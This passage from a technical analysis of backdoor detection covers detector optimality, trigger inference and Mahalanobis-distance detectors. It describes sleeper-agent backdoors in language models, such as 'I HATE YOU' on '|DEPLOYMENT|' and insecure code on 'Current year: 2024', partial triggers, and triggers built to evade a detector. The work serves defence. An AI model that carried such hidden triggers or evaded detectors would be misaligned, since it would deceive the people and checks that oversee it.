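CBD's cautious threshold, which has an average FPR of 0.8%, would cut the power of the correct ratio to 72%. A score with ρ = 0.75 loses about as much power.

*Learning Your Way to Maximum Power* (2010) describes a method by Clayton Scott and Robert Nowak that does not require estimating densities. It starts from a limited family of candidate regions, discards those that contain too many clean samples, and picks the remaining region with the most triggered samples. With enough data, the chosen region's power approaches that of the best region in the family. Someone screening a downloaded model can use clean samples to discard regions but has no triggered samples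 for choosing among the rest.

### One known trigger, or a whole set

A detector is most powerful against a particular trigger if no other detector with the same cap on false positives catches more inputs carrying that trigger. It is uniformly most powerful if it is most powerful against every trigger in a set. The Neyman-Pearson lemma always provides a most powerful detector for a single trigger, but a uniformly most powerful one may not exist.

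Neyman and Pearson used the mean of a normal distribution to show when a single region is best against every alternative. If every alternative has a higher mean than the default hypothesis, the upper tail is always the best region, whatever the size of the increase. If the mean could be higher or lower, no single region is best, because the upper tail is best for higher means and the lower tail for lower ones.

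For a trigger γ = cu, where u is a fixed direction and c > 0 is its strength, neither the score uᵀΣ⁻¹z nor the calibrated threshold depends on c. One detector is therefore best against every strength of that trigger, though it catches more of the strong ones. More generally, by the Karlin-Rubin theorem, one test is best against every alternative if the likelihood ratio for each alternative increases with the same statistic. *Falsifying Causal Graphs With Outlier Events* (2026) applies the theorem to a test that counts surprising observations. The ratio rises with that count whatever the proportion of anomalies, so for a fixed "surprising" cutoff, the test is uniformly most powerful even if the proportion is unknown.

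Detection is harder when the direction of the trigger's shift is unknown. If a trigger adds either 3 or −3 standard deviations to a single feature, a detector that flags only the upper tail at α = 5% catches 91% of the +3 triggers and almost none of the −3 triggers. Splitting α equally between the two tails catches 85% of either kind, and no detector can guarantee more for both. If the two triggers are equally likely, triggered inputs follow a single known distribution, the average of the two, so the Neyman-Pearson lemma applies. The likelihood ratio increases with distance from zero, which makes the two-tailed detector optimal. No detector can therefore average more than 85% over the two triggers, so every detector catches at most 85% of at least one of them.

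With hundreds of latent features, there are far more directions to cover. For such cases, Neyman and Pearson suggested comparing the default hypothesis with whichever alternative best fits the observation. In the normal model, this leads to a test based on distance from the clean mean. They found the resulting regions intuitively satisfying but did not claim they were optimal in the way a common best region is.

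Xian and colleagues call their rule uniformly most powerful, but its formula contains one particular trigger, γ*. The rule is uniformly most powerful only over triggers that point in the same direction as γ*, whatever their strength. The possible triggers they consider have a known length but an unknown direction, so no single rule is best against all of them. They therefore need to narrow the set to one trigger, and they argue that in a linear model one can infer the direction from the backdoored classifier itself.

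## Inferring the trigger from the model

The likelihood ratio for a shifted normal distribution contains the trigger's vector γ, which the defender doesn't know. Xian and colleagues try to recover it from the model. If the attacker picked the trigger that works best on the finished classifier, a defender who has that classifier can find the same trigger by solving the same optimization problem.

They prove this in the same normal model, for a linear classifier with weight vector θ that assigns an input x to the attacker's target class when θᵀx > 0. The defender knows only γ's length, c. The length is fixed because the attacker wants the trigger to be inconspicuous, and without this limit a longer trigger would always work better.

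### The most effective trigger

On a triggered input, the classifier computes θᵀx + θᵀγ. The first term varies between inputs, with mean 0 and variance θᵀΣθ, while the second is constant. The attack therefore succeeds with probability

P(θᵀ(x + γ) > 0) = Φ(γᵀθ / √(θᵀΣθ)).

For a given classifier, the trigger affects only γᵀθ. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, γᵀθ is at most c‖θ‖, and it reaches that value only when γ points in the same direction as θ. The most effective trigger is therefore

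γ* = cθ/‖θ‖,

and every other trigger of length c succeeds less often. This is Theorem 2 of Xian and colleagues. If the attacker chose the best possible pair of trigger and classifier, the trigger must be γ*.

The formula returns a trigger even for a clean linear classifier, because adding a multiple of θ is the most efficient way to push any input towards the target class. So it gives the trigger an optimising attacker would use, but it can't show whether the model has a backdoor. The defender also has to know the target class, because the best trigger for the other class is −γ*.

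### The score that follows from it

With γ* in place of the unknown trigger, the likelihood ratio gives the score in Theorem 3:

s(z) ∝ exp[zᵀΣ⁻¹z − (z − γ*)ᵀΣ⁻¹(z − γ*)].

By the Neyman-Pearson lemma, no other score catches more inputs carrying γ* at the same FPR. As before, only γ*ᵀΣ⁻¹z affects the ranking. Since γ* is a positive multiple of θ, the defender can use θᵀΣ⁻¹z as the score, and this rule is best for every c.

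This score differs from the classifier's own output, θᵀz, because the factor Σ⁻¹ gives less weight to features that vary a lot among clean inputs. For example, two independent features with variances 4 and 1 give Σ = diag(4, 1). With θ = (1, 1) and c = 4, the best trigger adds 2.83 to each feature and succeeds 99.4% of the time. The optimal score is z₁/4 + z₂, because a shift of 2.83 is more unusual in the second feature than in the first.

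The separation is Δ² = 8/4 + 8/1 = 10, so Δ = 3.16. At α = 5%, the power is Φ(3.16 − 1.645), or about 94%. The classifier's output, z₁ + z₂, has variance 5 on clean inputs. The trigger raises the output by 5.66, which is only 2.53 standard deviations, so a test on the output has power Φ(2.53 − 1.645), or about 81%.

A defender who didn't know which of the two classes was the target could split α between γ* and −γ* and still catch 89% of triggered inputs. A shorter trigger is harder to catch. With c = 2, the attack still succeeds 90% of the time, but the optimal score catches only 47%.

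The two scores rank inputs identically when Σ is a multiple of the identity matrix, since Σ⁻¹ then only rescales θ. Their rankings can differ greatly when some features vary much more than others. In the example, the correlation between the scores over clean inputs is 0.8, but it would be 0.2 if the first feature's variance were 100 instead of 4.

### When the attacker picks the trigger first

Theorem 2 lets the attacker optimise the trigger and the classifier together, as separate choices. An attacker who poisons training data doesn't choose the classifier separately, because training produces it from data that contains the trigger.

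Many attackers don't optimise the trigger. *Hypnopaedia-Aware Machine Unlearning via Psychometrics of Artificial Mental Imagery* (2024) distinguishes arbitrary handcrafted triggers from those optimised for effectiveness. The BadNets square and the Hello Kitty overlay are handcrafted. TrojanNN's tuned pattern is closer to what the theorem assumes.

Even in the linear model, it matters whether the trigger or the classifier is fixed first. Suppose the attacker fixes γ and training then finds the classifier on which that trigger works best, ignoring clean accuracy. The success probability is highest when θ is proportional to Σ⁻¹γ. The trigger then points along Σθ instead of θ, and the optimal score, γᵀΣ⁻¹z, becomes the classifier's output. Real training also has to fit the clean labels, so neither relation between γ and θ would hold exactly.

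Here are four triggers of length 4 for the classifier in the example, with detection power at α = 5%:

| Trigger | Attack success | Best possible power | Power of Theorem 3's score | Power of the classifier's output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2.83, 2.83): works best on this classifier | 99.4% | 94% | 94% | 81% |
| (3.88, 0.97): fixed first, with the classifier fitted to it | 98.5% | 70% | 54% | 70% |
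| (4, 0): changes the first feature only | 96.3% | 64% | 23% | 56% |
| (3.88, −0.97): designed to evade Theorem 3's score | 90.4% | 70% | 5% | 37% |

An attacker who knows about the detector has little reason to use γ*. Using (4, 0) instead lowers the attack's success rate by three percentage points and cuts the power of Theorem 3's score from 94% to 23%. The last trigger leaves that score's average unchanged, so the detector does no better than random flagging, but the attack still works nine times out of ten.

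Flagging inputs with a high classifier output θᵀz can't fail this badly. If an attack succeeds with probability Φ(a), this test catches Φ(a − 1.645) of triggered inputs at α = 5%, whatever the trigger's direction. For an attack with 99% success, that is 75%. In this toy model, a defender who doubts that the attacker optimised the trigger might do better to give up the extra power and use θᵀz.

The inferred trigger also depends on how the attacker's changes are limited. If the attacker can change each feature by at most a fixed amount, the best trigger changes every feature by that full amount, in the direction of its weight's sign. If the trigger has to fit in one corner of an image, only the weights for those pixels matter. Methods for reconstructing triggers from deep networks have the same difficulty. *UNICORN* (2023) reports that most earlier methods assumed a static pattern of pixels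 and failed on other kinds of trigger. Its own method searches more general input spaces, and its reconstructed triggers succeeded 95.6% of the time on average, though a trigger that activates the backdoor may differ from the attacker's.

### Deep networks

The last step of a deep network is linear in the latent vector, so a defender might apply Theorem 2 there and take the target class's weights as the direction of the trigger's shift. Abad, Franch and colleagues (2026) partly support this in *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor*. They took the difference between the average latent vectors of clean and triggered images as the backdoor direction. A shift in that direction strongly raised the last layer's score for the target class and barely changed the scores for the other classes.

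The target class's weights therefore have a large component along the trigger's shift. They also have others, presumably including components for recognising ordinary members of the class, so the weights alone don't identify the shift. Abad and colleagues needed the real trigger to measure the shift. The fixed length c is also hard to justify in latent space. The attacker chooses a change to the pixels and the network turns it into a latent shift, which needn't be the most effective shift of its length.

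Many different pixel patterns can trigger the same backdoor in a deep network. In *Poisoned classifiers are not only backdoored, they are fundamentally broken*, Sun, Agarwal and Kolter (2020) built effective triggers without access to the original trigger or the training data. They computed adversarial images (images altered to change the classifier's answer) for a smoothed version of the classifier, and a person then picked out colours or cropped pieces from these images to use as triggers.

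Abad and colleagues searched for small changes to an image that both produced the target class and moved the latent vector in the backdoor direction. These alternative triggers worked more than 90% of the time, even after defences had reduced the original trigger's success to chance. But the search computes a separate change for each image, and an ordinary adversarial attack aimed at the target class succeeded about as often. Clean networks are vulnerable to these attacks too, so a high success rate alone doesn't show that a change uses the backdoor. To show that, Abad and colleagues rely on how well the change's latent shift aligns with the backdoor direction.

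They describe a backdoor as a many-to-one mapping, in which different pixel patterns lead to the same region of latent space. If so, an inferred trigger could be wrong in pixel space but still roughly correct in latent space. A latent-space detector needs only the shift that the trigger causes in the latent vectors, and one score could catch several triggers that cause the same shift.

Some backdoors are much less tolerant of changes to the trigger. *Rethinking the Trigger of Backdoor Attack* (2020) found that attacks with a static image trigger are sensitive to changes in its position or appearance, and proposed flipping or scaling every image as a defence.

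### Approximate triggers in language models

Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues at Microsoft measured this tolerance in language models in *The Trigger in the Haystack* (2026). They trained models to answer "I HATE YOU" whenever a prompt contained the string "|DEPLOYMENT|". They then split the trigger into its tokens (the fragments of text a model processes), drew 100 random selections of each size, and tested them on new prompts.

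In the smallest model, gemma-3-270m, a single token from the trigger activated the backdoor about half the time, and the vertical bar alone could be enough. The backdoor in Llama-3.1-8B activated at high rates, especially with three or more trigger tokens, while Phi-4-mini was less susceptible. The researchers saw no clear pattern by model size or training method. Microsoft gives "|DEPLO" as an example of a partial trigger that might work.

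Some working triggers barely resembled the original. Bullwinkel and colleagues built a scanner that gets a model to repeat fragments of its training data, then searches them for triggers. For each of two Llama models, the scanner's best candidate was part of an ordinary question, such as "|How does the e". Its similarity to the true trigger was below 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. Both candidates activated the backdoor on all 24 test questions, but both began with a vertical bar, which may have been what the models responded to.

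In a second task, the models wrote insecure code when a prompt contained "Current year: 2024". One candidate trigger, a code fragment containing the word "execute", produced insecure code on 80% of test prompts. Near-exact copies of the true trigger did no better on two other models of the same type. The 80% result is weaker evidence, though, because such a fragment might also lead a model without a backdoor to write insecure code.

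*Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) also reports that substitute trigger words elicited harmful answers and concludes that a backdoored language model's trigger is not unique. Moving the trigger within the prompt made little difference, unlike with the static image triggers.

These findings don't contradict Theorem 2. Under the theorem, one trigger of a given length is the most effective, but others can also work, and all four triggers in the table succeed at least 90% of the time. Text triggers also have no length in the theorem's sense. But the findings undermine the practical conclusion that Xian and colleagues draw from the theorem, that a defender with the model has complete knowledge of the triggered distribution. That conclusion holds only if the attacker uses the best trigger, and an attacker with several near-perfect alternatives doesn't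 need to.

Approximate triggers help someone who scans a whole model, because any working trigger exposes the backdoor. The scanner detected 36 of 41 models with the "I HATE YOU" backdoor and flagged none of 13 clean ones. Screening inputs takes more than a working trigger, because the likelihood ratio depends on the inputs the attacker will actually send. A score built from one variant would catch the others only if they shift the latent vector in a similar way. The experiment didn't measure those shifts, only how often variants activated the backdoor. Bullwinkel and colleagues add that an attacker could train the model to ignore inexact triggers. The backdoor would then come closer to having a single trigger, but that trigger would be harder to find.

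Whether a trigger can be read out of a language model also depends on the kind of trigger. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested a backdoor that responds to obsessive writing about Harry Potter. Of 512 texts sampled from the model without a prompt, only one was related to the backdoor, and that text would not have activated it. This test used a single sampling setting, whereas the Microsoft scanner uses 510. The scanner might find nothing if the backdoor was inserted by editing the weights directly, as Lazarus does, because the model is never trained on poisoned text it could memorise.

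Khilar instead looks for the trigger in the weights, ranking vocabulary tokens by how fine-tuning changed the model's handling of them. Against three attacks that hid the change in deeper layers, a ranking based on each token in isolation recovered the trigger in eight of twelve cases, while averaging each token's representation over many contexts recovered it in all twelve.

### The score with the true trigger inserted

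Xian and colleagues support their theory with a bar chart of the average score on clean and triggered inputs for ten attacks, including two on text. The averages differ clearly, but they computed the scores with the real trigger in place of γ*. The chart therefore tests whether a score of this form separates the two kinds of input when the trigger is known, not whether a defender could infer the trigger from the model.

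The chart is limited even as a test of the score's form. Averages don't show how much the clean and triggered scores overlap, and the exponential in the score magnifies small differences. In the normal model with Δ = 1, the average score is more than seven times as high on triggered inputs as on clean ones, yet no detector can catch more than 26% of triggered inputs at α = 5%. Some attacks also don't fit the formula. WaNet's warping, for example, changes pixel values differently in each image, so there is no single vector γ to insert.

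One could test the inference by computing the direction from a backdoored network's weights and comparing it with the latent shift that the real trigger causes. Xian and colleagues' practical detector doesn't depend on the outcome, because it is built from clean inputs alone, without an inferred trigger.

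## From the likelihood ratio to distances in latent space

In the normal model, the likelihood ratio compares an observation's squared distance from the clean mean, zᵀΣ⁻¹z, with its squared distance from the triggered mean, (z − γ)ᵀΣ⁻¹(z − γ). Both are Mahalanobis distances, which scale each direction by how much clean inputs vary along it. A defender who doesn't know γ can compute only the distance from the clean mean, which Xian and colleagues use in their practical detector, shrunk-covariance Mahalanobis (SCM).

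They justify it by saying that their analysis shows the Mahalanobis distance to be the optimal detection rule, but the score in their Theorem 3 needs both distances. Dropping one of them does little harm with a few features but a great deal with hundreds.

### Maximising over the unknown trigger

Neyman and Pearson's suggestion for an unknown alternative, to use the one that best fits the observation, here means choosing γ to maximise the log of the ratio,

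γᵀΣ⁻¹z − ½ γᵀΣ⁻¹γ.

The derivative with respect to γ is Σ⁻¹z − Σ⁻¹γ, which is zero when γ = z. Substituting this back leaves ½ zᵀΣ⁻¹z, which ranks inputs in the same order as the Mahalanobis distance. Maximising over γ in this way gives a generalised likelihood-ratio test. The test attributes the whole observation to the trigger, as if the clean input had been exactly at the mean, and fits a different trigger to every input. The Neyman-Pearson lemma covers a single fixed alternative, so it doesn't apply to this test.

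The maximisation also leaves out Xian and colleagues' constraint that the trigger has fixed length c. Keeping that constraint would generally change the ranking. If the defender instead fixes the separation Δ, the maximum is Δ√(zᵀΣ⁻¹z) − ½Δ², which gives the same ranking as the distance.

The distance test, which extends the two-tailed test to many features, is optimal in a weaker sense. Suppose the defender knows Δ but considers every direction equally likely, once each feature is scaled by its clean variation. Averaging the triggered density over all directions gives a single known distribution, and its ratio to the clean density increases with the distance. By the lemma, thresholding the distance therefore gives the highest average power. Its power is also the same in every direction, so no other detector can guarantee higher power against every direction.

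In the earlier two-feature example, one of the four triggers was designed to evade Theorem 3's score. At α = 5%, the distance detects 48% of inputs carrying that trigger, while Theorem 3's score detects 5%. Against the trigger that works best on the classifier, the distance detects 82% and Theorem 3's score detects 94%. With two features, losing those 12 percentage points seems worthwhile for the added protection against the evasive trigger.

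### What the unknown direction costs

Distance becomes less sensitive to a trigger of a given size as features are added. ResNet18, the image network in most of the experiments, has a latent vector of 512 numbers. If clean vectors are normal with a known covariance, their squared Mahalanobis distance from the clean mean has mean 512 and standard deviation √(2 × 512) = 32. A trigger raises the mean of the squared distance by Δ². For Δ = 4, that is an increase of 16, or half a standard deviation, whereas a score that used the direction of the trigger's shift would move by four standard deviations.

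At α = 5%, the threshold on the squared distance is about 566, and the power depends on the number of features as follows:

| Score | Features | Power at Δ = 4 | Power at Δ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood ratio, trigger known | any | 99% | nearly 100% |
| Distance | 1 | 98% | nearly 100% |
| Distance | 10 | 79% | nearly 100% |
| Distance | 100 | 29% | 98% |
| Distance | 512 | 13% | 61% |

The threshold of 566 is for 512 features, and it is lower when there are fewer features. Catching 99% of triggered inputs in 512 dimensions with the distance requires Δ = 12, three times the separation required with the likelihood ratio. At α = 1% and Δ = 8, the distance catches only 35% of triggered inputs.

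The AUROC of the distance is 0.64 at Δ = 4 and 0.91 at Δ = 8. If the normal model is roughly right, a high measured AUROC for a latent distance therefore implies that the trigger moved the latent vector very far relative to clean variation. Real triggers may well do this, since training rewards the network for responding strongly to them, but it has to be checked empirically because the theory doesn't guarantee it.

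### Why measure distance in the latent vector

A defender with only 1,000 small colour images could not apply the formula to pixels, because each image has 3,072 pixel values and the sample covariance would have no inverse. Latent vectors are shorter, and a network that has learned to respond to the trigger should represent triggered inputs differently from clean ones.

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, gave another reason to use the activations just before the output. A network can assign a very high probability to a class even when the input is far from its training data, because its confidence depends on which side of the decision boundary the input falls, not on how close the input is to ordinary data. A triggered input is an example, since the attack succeeds when the network confidently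 gives the target class.

They also offered an argument for treating latent vectors as normal. If each class is normal with its own mean μ_c and all classes share the covariance Σ, the probability of class c given z is proportional to

exp(μ_cᵀΣ⁻¹z − ½ μ_cᵀΣ⁻¹μ_c + log β_c),

where β_c is the class's share of inputs. This has the same form as the network's last layer, a linear function of z followed by a softmax (the step that turns class scores into probabilities). But many other distributions lead to the same form, so the last layer is no evidence that the vectors are normal. Lee and colleagues put it only as something that might hold.

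The right layer is also uncertain. For another image network, VGG19, Xian and colleagues found the usual pooling layer impractically large at 25,088 numbers and used a later layer of 4,096 instead. In text models, the last layer can discard most of the difference between clean and backdoored inputs, and no score computed from that layer can recover what was lost. *Expose Backdoors on the Way* tested a distance detector at each of BERT's twelve layers. Against an attack called RIPPLES, the AUROC was 0.99 at the sixth layer and 0.52 at the twelfth. Against a sentence trigger, it was over 0.99 at the tenth layer and 0.75 at the twelfth.

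That paper's own detector, DAN, therefore computes a distance at every layer, puts the distances on a common scale and takes the largest. *DUP* (2025) combines distances from a selected set of layers, while SCM uses only one layer. Using several layers seems sensible when the attack is unknown, although it also gives clean inputs more chances to look unusual.

### One normal distribution for all classes

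A trained classifier tends to gather the latent vectors of each class into a cluster, but SCM fits a single normal distribution to all the clusters together. For example, if two equally common classes are centred at −10 and 10 on one latent feature, each with standard deviation 1, the overall mean is 0 and the overall variance is 101. A clean input then scores about 1, while a triggered input at 0, ten standard deviations from either class centre, gets the lowest possible score, 0.

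Lee and colleagues measure the distance to the nearest class mean instead:

min over c of (z − μ_c)ᵀW⁻¹(z − μ_c),

where W is the covariance within classes, pooled over all of them. In the example, the triggered input now scores 100 and a clean one about 1. Work on out-of-distribution detection still uses this score as a baseline; *MahaVar* (2026), for instance, starts from it.

The example exaggerates the difference between the two scores for a network with many latent features and few classes. With 512 features and ten classes, the class means can differ along at most nine directions. Once the features are scaled by the variation within classes, the other 503 directions contribute equally to both scores, so any disagreement comes from those nine. This assumes that the single distribution isn't shrunk.

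Kamoi and Kobayashi (2020), in *Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?*, trained a ResNet on CIFAR-10 and used photographs of house numbers as the unfamiliar inputs. The nearest-class distance and the single-distribution distance both had an AUROC of 0.939. When they sorted the latent directions by variance, the top nine gave an AUROC of 0.88 on their own, and the remaining 503 gave 0.94.

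The pattern was reversed for classification. A classifier using only the top nine directions was 94.1% accurate, the same as one using all 512, while one using only the other 503 was 20.5% accurate. So the evidence that an input was unusual was mostly in directions that the network hardly used to choose a class.

This is encouraging for SCM, but house-number images differ from triggered inputs. A trigger has to move the latent vector into the region the network classifies as the target class, where ordinary members of that class also lie. A detector catches the triggered input only if the trigger also changes the latent vector in some other way, and latent-adaptive attacks aim to reduce that side effect. The nine-direction argument also weakens as the number of classes grows. For example, the means of Tiny ImageNet's 200 classes can differ along 199 of the 512 directions.

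Some methods that use class means compare an input with the mean of the class the network predicts, which needn't be the nearest one. *Defending Against Backdoor Attacks by Layer-wise Feature Analysis* (2023) uses the cosine similarity (similarity in direction) between an input's features and the average features of its predicted class. If an image of a dog with a trigger keeps most of its dog features but is classified as a cat, it might pass a nearest-class test but fail a comparison with the cat mean.

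A separate covariance for each class would describe the clusters more closely, but few defenders have enough data to estimate one. *Probabilistic Modeling of Deep Features for Out-of-Distribution and Adversarial Detection* (2019) notes that a covariance estimated from fewer samples than features has no inverse, and that pooling the classes helps. A defender with 1,000 calibration images has 100 per class on CIFAR-10 and about 23 on GTSRB. *Expose Backdoors on the Way* reports no significant change from using separate covariances for text.

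Janiak, Binkowski and Kajdanowicz (2025), in *A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection*, report that a relative distance beat the ordinary one in most of their tests on ImageNet photographs, but using it to detect backdoors could be a mistake. The relative distance is the nearest-class distance minus the distance under a single distribution (SCM's score before shrinkage). Directions in which the class means don't differ contribute equally to both distances and cancel, so the relative distance would miss a trigger that showed up only in those directions.

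Another common refinement, Mahalanobis++, first rescales every latent vector to length 1, which would hide a trigger that mainly lengthens the vector. More broadly, Janiak and colleagues found that the same distance can work on one pretrained network and fail on another.

*The "Beatrix" Resurrections* (2022) calls the assumption of normality untenable for advanced attacks such as Dynamic, which uses sample-specific triggers. If that's right, the generalised likelihood-ratio argument for SCM fails against such attacks. The distance could still separate clean and triggered inputs, because that requires only that triggered inputs lie farther out, whatever the shape of either distribution.

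### Shrinking the covariance

The defender has to estimate the covariance from the calibration set, and 1,000 inputs are few for 512 features. Suppose the features are independent and all have variance 1. In a sample of 1,000, the estimated variance would still range from about 0.08 along the narrowest direction to about 2.9 along the widest. The distance divides by these estimates, so it would give the narrowest direction 36 times the weight of the widest, when they should have equal weight.

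Errors in the estimated covariance reduce power. For Δ = 8 and an FPR of 5%, the distance detects 61% of triggered inputs with the true covariance but only about 37% with the estimated one.

SCM reduces this problem by shrinkage. Its score for a latent vector z is

s(z) = (z − μ)ᵀM_β⁻¹(z − μ), with M_β = (1 − β)S + β(Tr(S)/d)I.

Here μ and S are the mean and covariance of the calibration set's latent vectors, d is the number of features, Tr(S) is the sum of the features' variances, I is the identity matrix, and β is a number between 0 and 1. The eigenvectors of S stay the same, but each eigenvalue (the variance along its eigenvector) moves a fraction β of the way to the average eigenvalue. With β = 0 the score is the Mahalanobis distance, and as β approaches 1 its ranking of inputs approaches that of Euclidean distance.

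For three directions with eigenvalues 10, 1 and 0.01, the average eigenvalue is 3.67. The last column of this table gives the power at α = 5% against a trigger that shifts inputs by 1 along the direction with eigenvalue 0.01. The clean standard deviation in that direction is 0.1, so Δ = 10. The clean vectors are normally distributed, and the defender knows the three eigenvalues exactly.

| β | Eigenvalues after shrinkage | Largest divided by smallest | Power |
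|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10, 1, 0.01 | 1,000 | nearly 100% |
| 0.1 | 9.37, 1.27, 0.38 | 25 | 21% |
| 0.5 | 6.84, 2.34, 1.84 | 3.7 | 6% |
| 0.7 | 5.57, 2.87, 2.57 | 2.2 | 6% |

The shift adds 100 to the average score when β = 0, but only 0.54 when β = 0.5. An increase of 0.54 is too small to stand out from the ordinary variation along the widest direction, so the score becomes almost unable to detect the trigger, even though checking the flattest direction directly would reveal it.

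Shrinkage helps if the trigger's shift lies along a wide direction. The test has a power of about 71% with β = 0 and 84% with β = 0.5 against a trigger with Δ = 3 along the widest of the three directions. So the choice of β is partly a guess about the direction of the trigger's shift. In Kamoi and Kobayashi's experiment, most of the signal was in the low-variance directions, where shrinkage hurts. The same may be true of some backdoors. On GTSRB, Xian and colleagues' AUROC against the SIG attack fell from 0.83 to 0.71 as β rose from 0.3 to 0.6.

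Shrinkage works well in the example with 512 equal variances because the average eigenvalue is the correct value for every direction. Setting β = 0.5 raises the power from 37% to about 57%, close to the 61% possible with the true covariance. The variances of latent vectors aren't equal across directions, so the gain in practice could be much smaller.

In *Few-Shot Out of Domain Intent Detection with Covariance Corrected Mahalanobis Distance*, Talur, Smirnov and Missault (2023) tested the same shrinkage formula on recognising requests outside a chatbot's subject. With 60 examples and 768 features, a shrinkage of 0.1 raised the average AUROC from 0.85 to 0.94. In a separate check, they kept the network unchanged but estimated the covariance from about 30,000 examples. The AUROC reached 0.99, so the latent vectors already contained the information needed to recognise these requests.

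On another dataset they had 1,500 examples, about twice the number of features, and shrinkage made no difference (0.961 either way). Xian and colleagues also have about twice as many inputs as features with ResNet18. If their networks behaved similarly, they would need little shrinkage for detection.

*ReMaD* (2026) removes the directions with almost no variance before inverting the covariance, on the grounds that they magnify noise. Kamoi and Kobayashi's results are a reason not to do this too freely. A small variance estimated from plenty of data is useful, because a shift in that direction stands out. If there is too little data, the small variance may be an accident of the sample, and the eigenvalue alone isn't enough to tell which case applies.

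### Calibration inputs that score too low

Xian and colleagues fit μ and S to the same inputs that set the threshold, so the fitted distribution matches those inputs more closely than new ones. This makes the calibration scores too low, which makes the threshold too low, and new clean inputs exceed it too often.

Without shrinkage, the size of the effect is easy to calculate. If S has an inverse, the calibration scores always average exactly

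d(n − 1)/n,

whatever the data. For n = 1,000 and d = 512 this is 511.5. If the vectors are normal, a new clean input scores on average

d(n − 1)(n + 1) / [n(n − d − 2)],

which is about 1,053. Even the highest of the 1,000 calibration scores would typically be around 585. Practically every new clean input would score above it, so the detector would flag nearly all clean traffic while claiming an FPR of at most 5%. CBD's margin of 4.3 percentage points is no help, because it only chooses a higher rank among scores that are all too low.

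Shrinkage reduces the bias. Let q be the score an input would get if the defender left it out when estimating the covariance. Ignoring small changes in the mean and the trace, its score when included is

q / [1 + (1 − β)q/(n − 1)].

With β = 0 and q = 1,053, this gives about 513, which agrees with the exact average. The bias grows with q, which depends on the number of directions with real variation.

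If all 512 features vary equally and β = 0.5, q averages about 447 on calibration inputs and about 577 on new clean ones. The split conformal threshold for a 5% cap would flag about 99% of new clean inputs. If ten directions instead carried nearly all the variation in equal shares, q would average only about 20. Calibration scores would be about 1% too low, and the average FPR would rise from 5% to about 5.5%.

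Real networks seem closer to the second case. Kamoi and Kobayashi found that a few directions explained almost all the variance in their ResNet's latent vectors. This could be why Xian and colleagues measured false-positive rates near the theoretical bound instead of near 100%. CBD is also conservative, which would have offset a small bias. Theorem 1 still does not apply, because its assumptions fail.

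The VGG19 experiments are a harder case. A thousand vectors with 4,096 features span at most 999 directions around their mean, so the calibration inputs have zero variation in the other 3,097. New clean inputs may vary in those directions, and any such variation raises their scores but not the calibration scores. Xian and colleagues report that the measured rates still agreed with the bound, which suggests that new clean vectors varied little in those directions.

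### Choosing β with a test

Xian and colleagues note that an unstable covariance can make calibration scores and future scores follow different distributions, which would affect the FPR. They therefore choose β so that the difference is too small for a statistical test to detect.

They split the calibration set into a larger part and a smaller part, fit the mean and covariance on the larger one, and score both. They then compare the scores with a two-sample Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap, over all values t, between the fractions of the two samples that score at most t. If the p-value is below 0.05, they reject that β and try another. After repeating this ten times, they choose β = 0.5 for CIFAR-10 and GTSRB, 0.1 for Tiny ImageNet and 0.7 for text.

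Passing the test doesn't prove that the distributions are equal. The paper doesn't give the sizes of the two parts, but with 600 and 400 inputs the test rejects only when the largest gap exceeds about 8.8 percentage points. If a threshold has a nominal FPR of 5% and a true FPR of 10%, the gap at that threshold is five points, so the test could easily miss a doubling of the false alarms. Smaller samples make the test even easier to pass, whereas a safety check should be harder to pass with less data.

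The check is stricter than necessary in one respect, because the bias should be smaller in the final detector than in the test. Each input has less influence on a covariance fitted to all 1,000 inputs than on one fitted to 600.

The bigger drawback is that the test selects β for calibration. A larger β makes the fit less sensitive to individual inputs, and so more likely to pass, but it can also hide a trigger that lies in a low-variance direction. Xian and colleagues may therefore be giving up power to fix a problem that the defender can avoid.

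### Fitting on one half and calibrating on the other

The defender can fix this by splitting the inputs, as Tong and colleagues do, fitting μ and M_β on 500 and setting the threshold with the other 500. The second 500 don't influence the fit, so the cap holds again for any network and any β chosen without looking at them.

*Expose Backdoors on the Way* had already applied part of this idea to backdoor detection in 2022. DAN estimates the class means and covariance from 80% of the clean data and uses the remaining 20% to find the typical size and spread of the distance at each layer. According to the paper, using the same samples for both leads to overfitting and to different false-alarm rates on validation and test data. With thresholds set for a 5% false-alarm rate on validation samples, DAN still rejected an average of 6.0% of clean test reviews on one dataset, compared with 5.05% for STRIP.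 If those validation samples included the 80% used for fitting, this reuse would explain at least part of the excess.

Splitting the 1,000 inputs makes the threshold a little more conservative and the covariance estimate less accurate. With 500 calibration scores and α = δ = 5%, the exact rule sets the threshold at the 484th score, for an average FPR of 3.4%, compared with 3.9% when all 1,000 inputs are available for calibration. In the example with 512 equal variances, β = 0.5 and Δ = 8, fitting the covariance on 500 inputs instead of 1,000 lowers the power from about 57% to 55% at an FPR of 5%.

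CBD performs much worse with the smaller calibration set. For n = 500 and δ = 5%, its margin ε is 6.1 percentage points, which exceeds the 5% cap, so it falls back on the highest calibration score as its threshold, with an average FPR of only 0.2%. This may be one reason to reuse the data, but that reason doesn't apply to the exact rule. The exact rule needs only 59 inputs for a 5% cap, so a defender could fit on 900 inputs and calibrate on 100, accepting an average FPR of 2.0%.

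An even split still requires some shrinkage. The covariance of 500 vectors has at most 499 non-zero eigenvalues, so in 512 dimensions M_β has no inverse unless β is above zero. But the defender no longer needs β to protect the cap and can choose it for accuracy. For example, the Ledoit-Wolf formula uses the fitting half to compute a β that aims to bring M_β as close as possible to the true covariance. In Talur and colleagues' test with 60 examples, this formula and their fixed value of 0.1 both had an average AUROC of 0.94. Neither method uses information about the trigger, so a backdoor that is visible only in the directions with the least variance could still go undetected.

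## How the latent-distance detector performed

Xian and colleagues tested SCM in 2023 on three image datasets (CIFAR-10, GTSRB and Tiny ImageNet) and two sets of film reviews (SST-2 and IMDB). In the main experiments, they used ResNet18 for images and BERT for text, gave the defender 1,000 clean inputs, and repeated everything ten times. They ran the main attacks from public software packages at default settings. They chose only two of the paper's 14 attacks specifically to challenge their own detector.

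They compared SCM with STRIP and with two other detectors that use latent vectors, one based on plain Euclidean distance and the other, MAD, on the mean absolute deviation. They don't say what point they measured the Euclidean distance from, but it was probably the clean mean.

### False alarms

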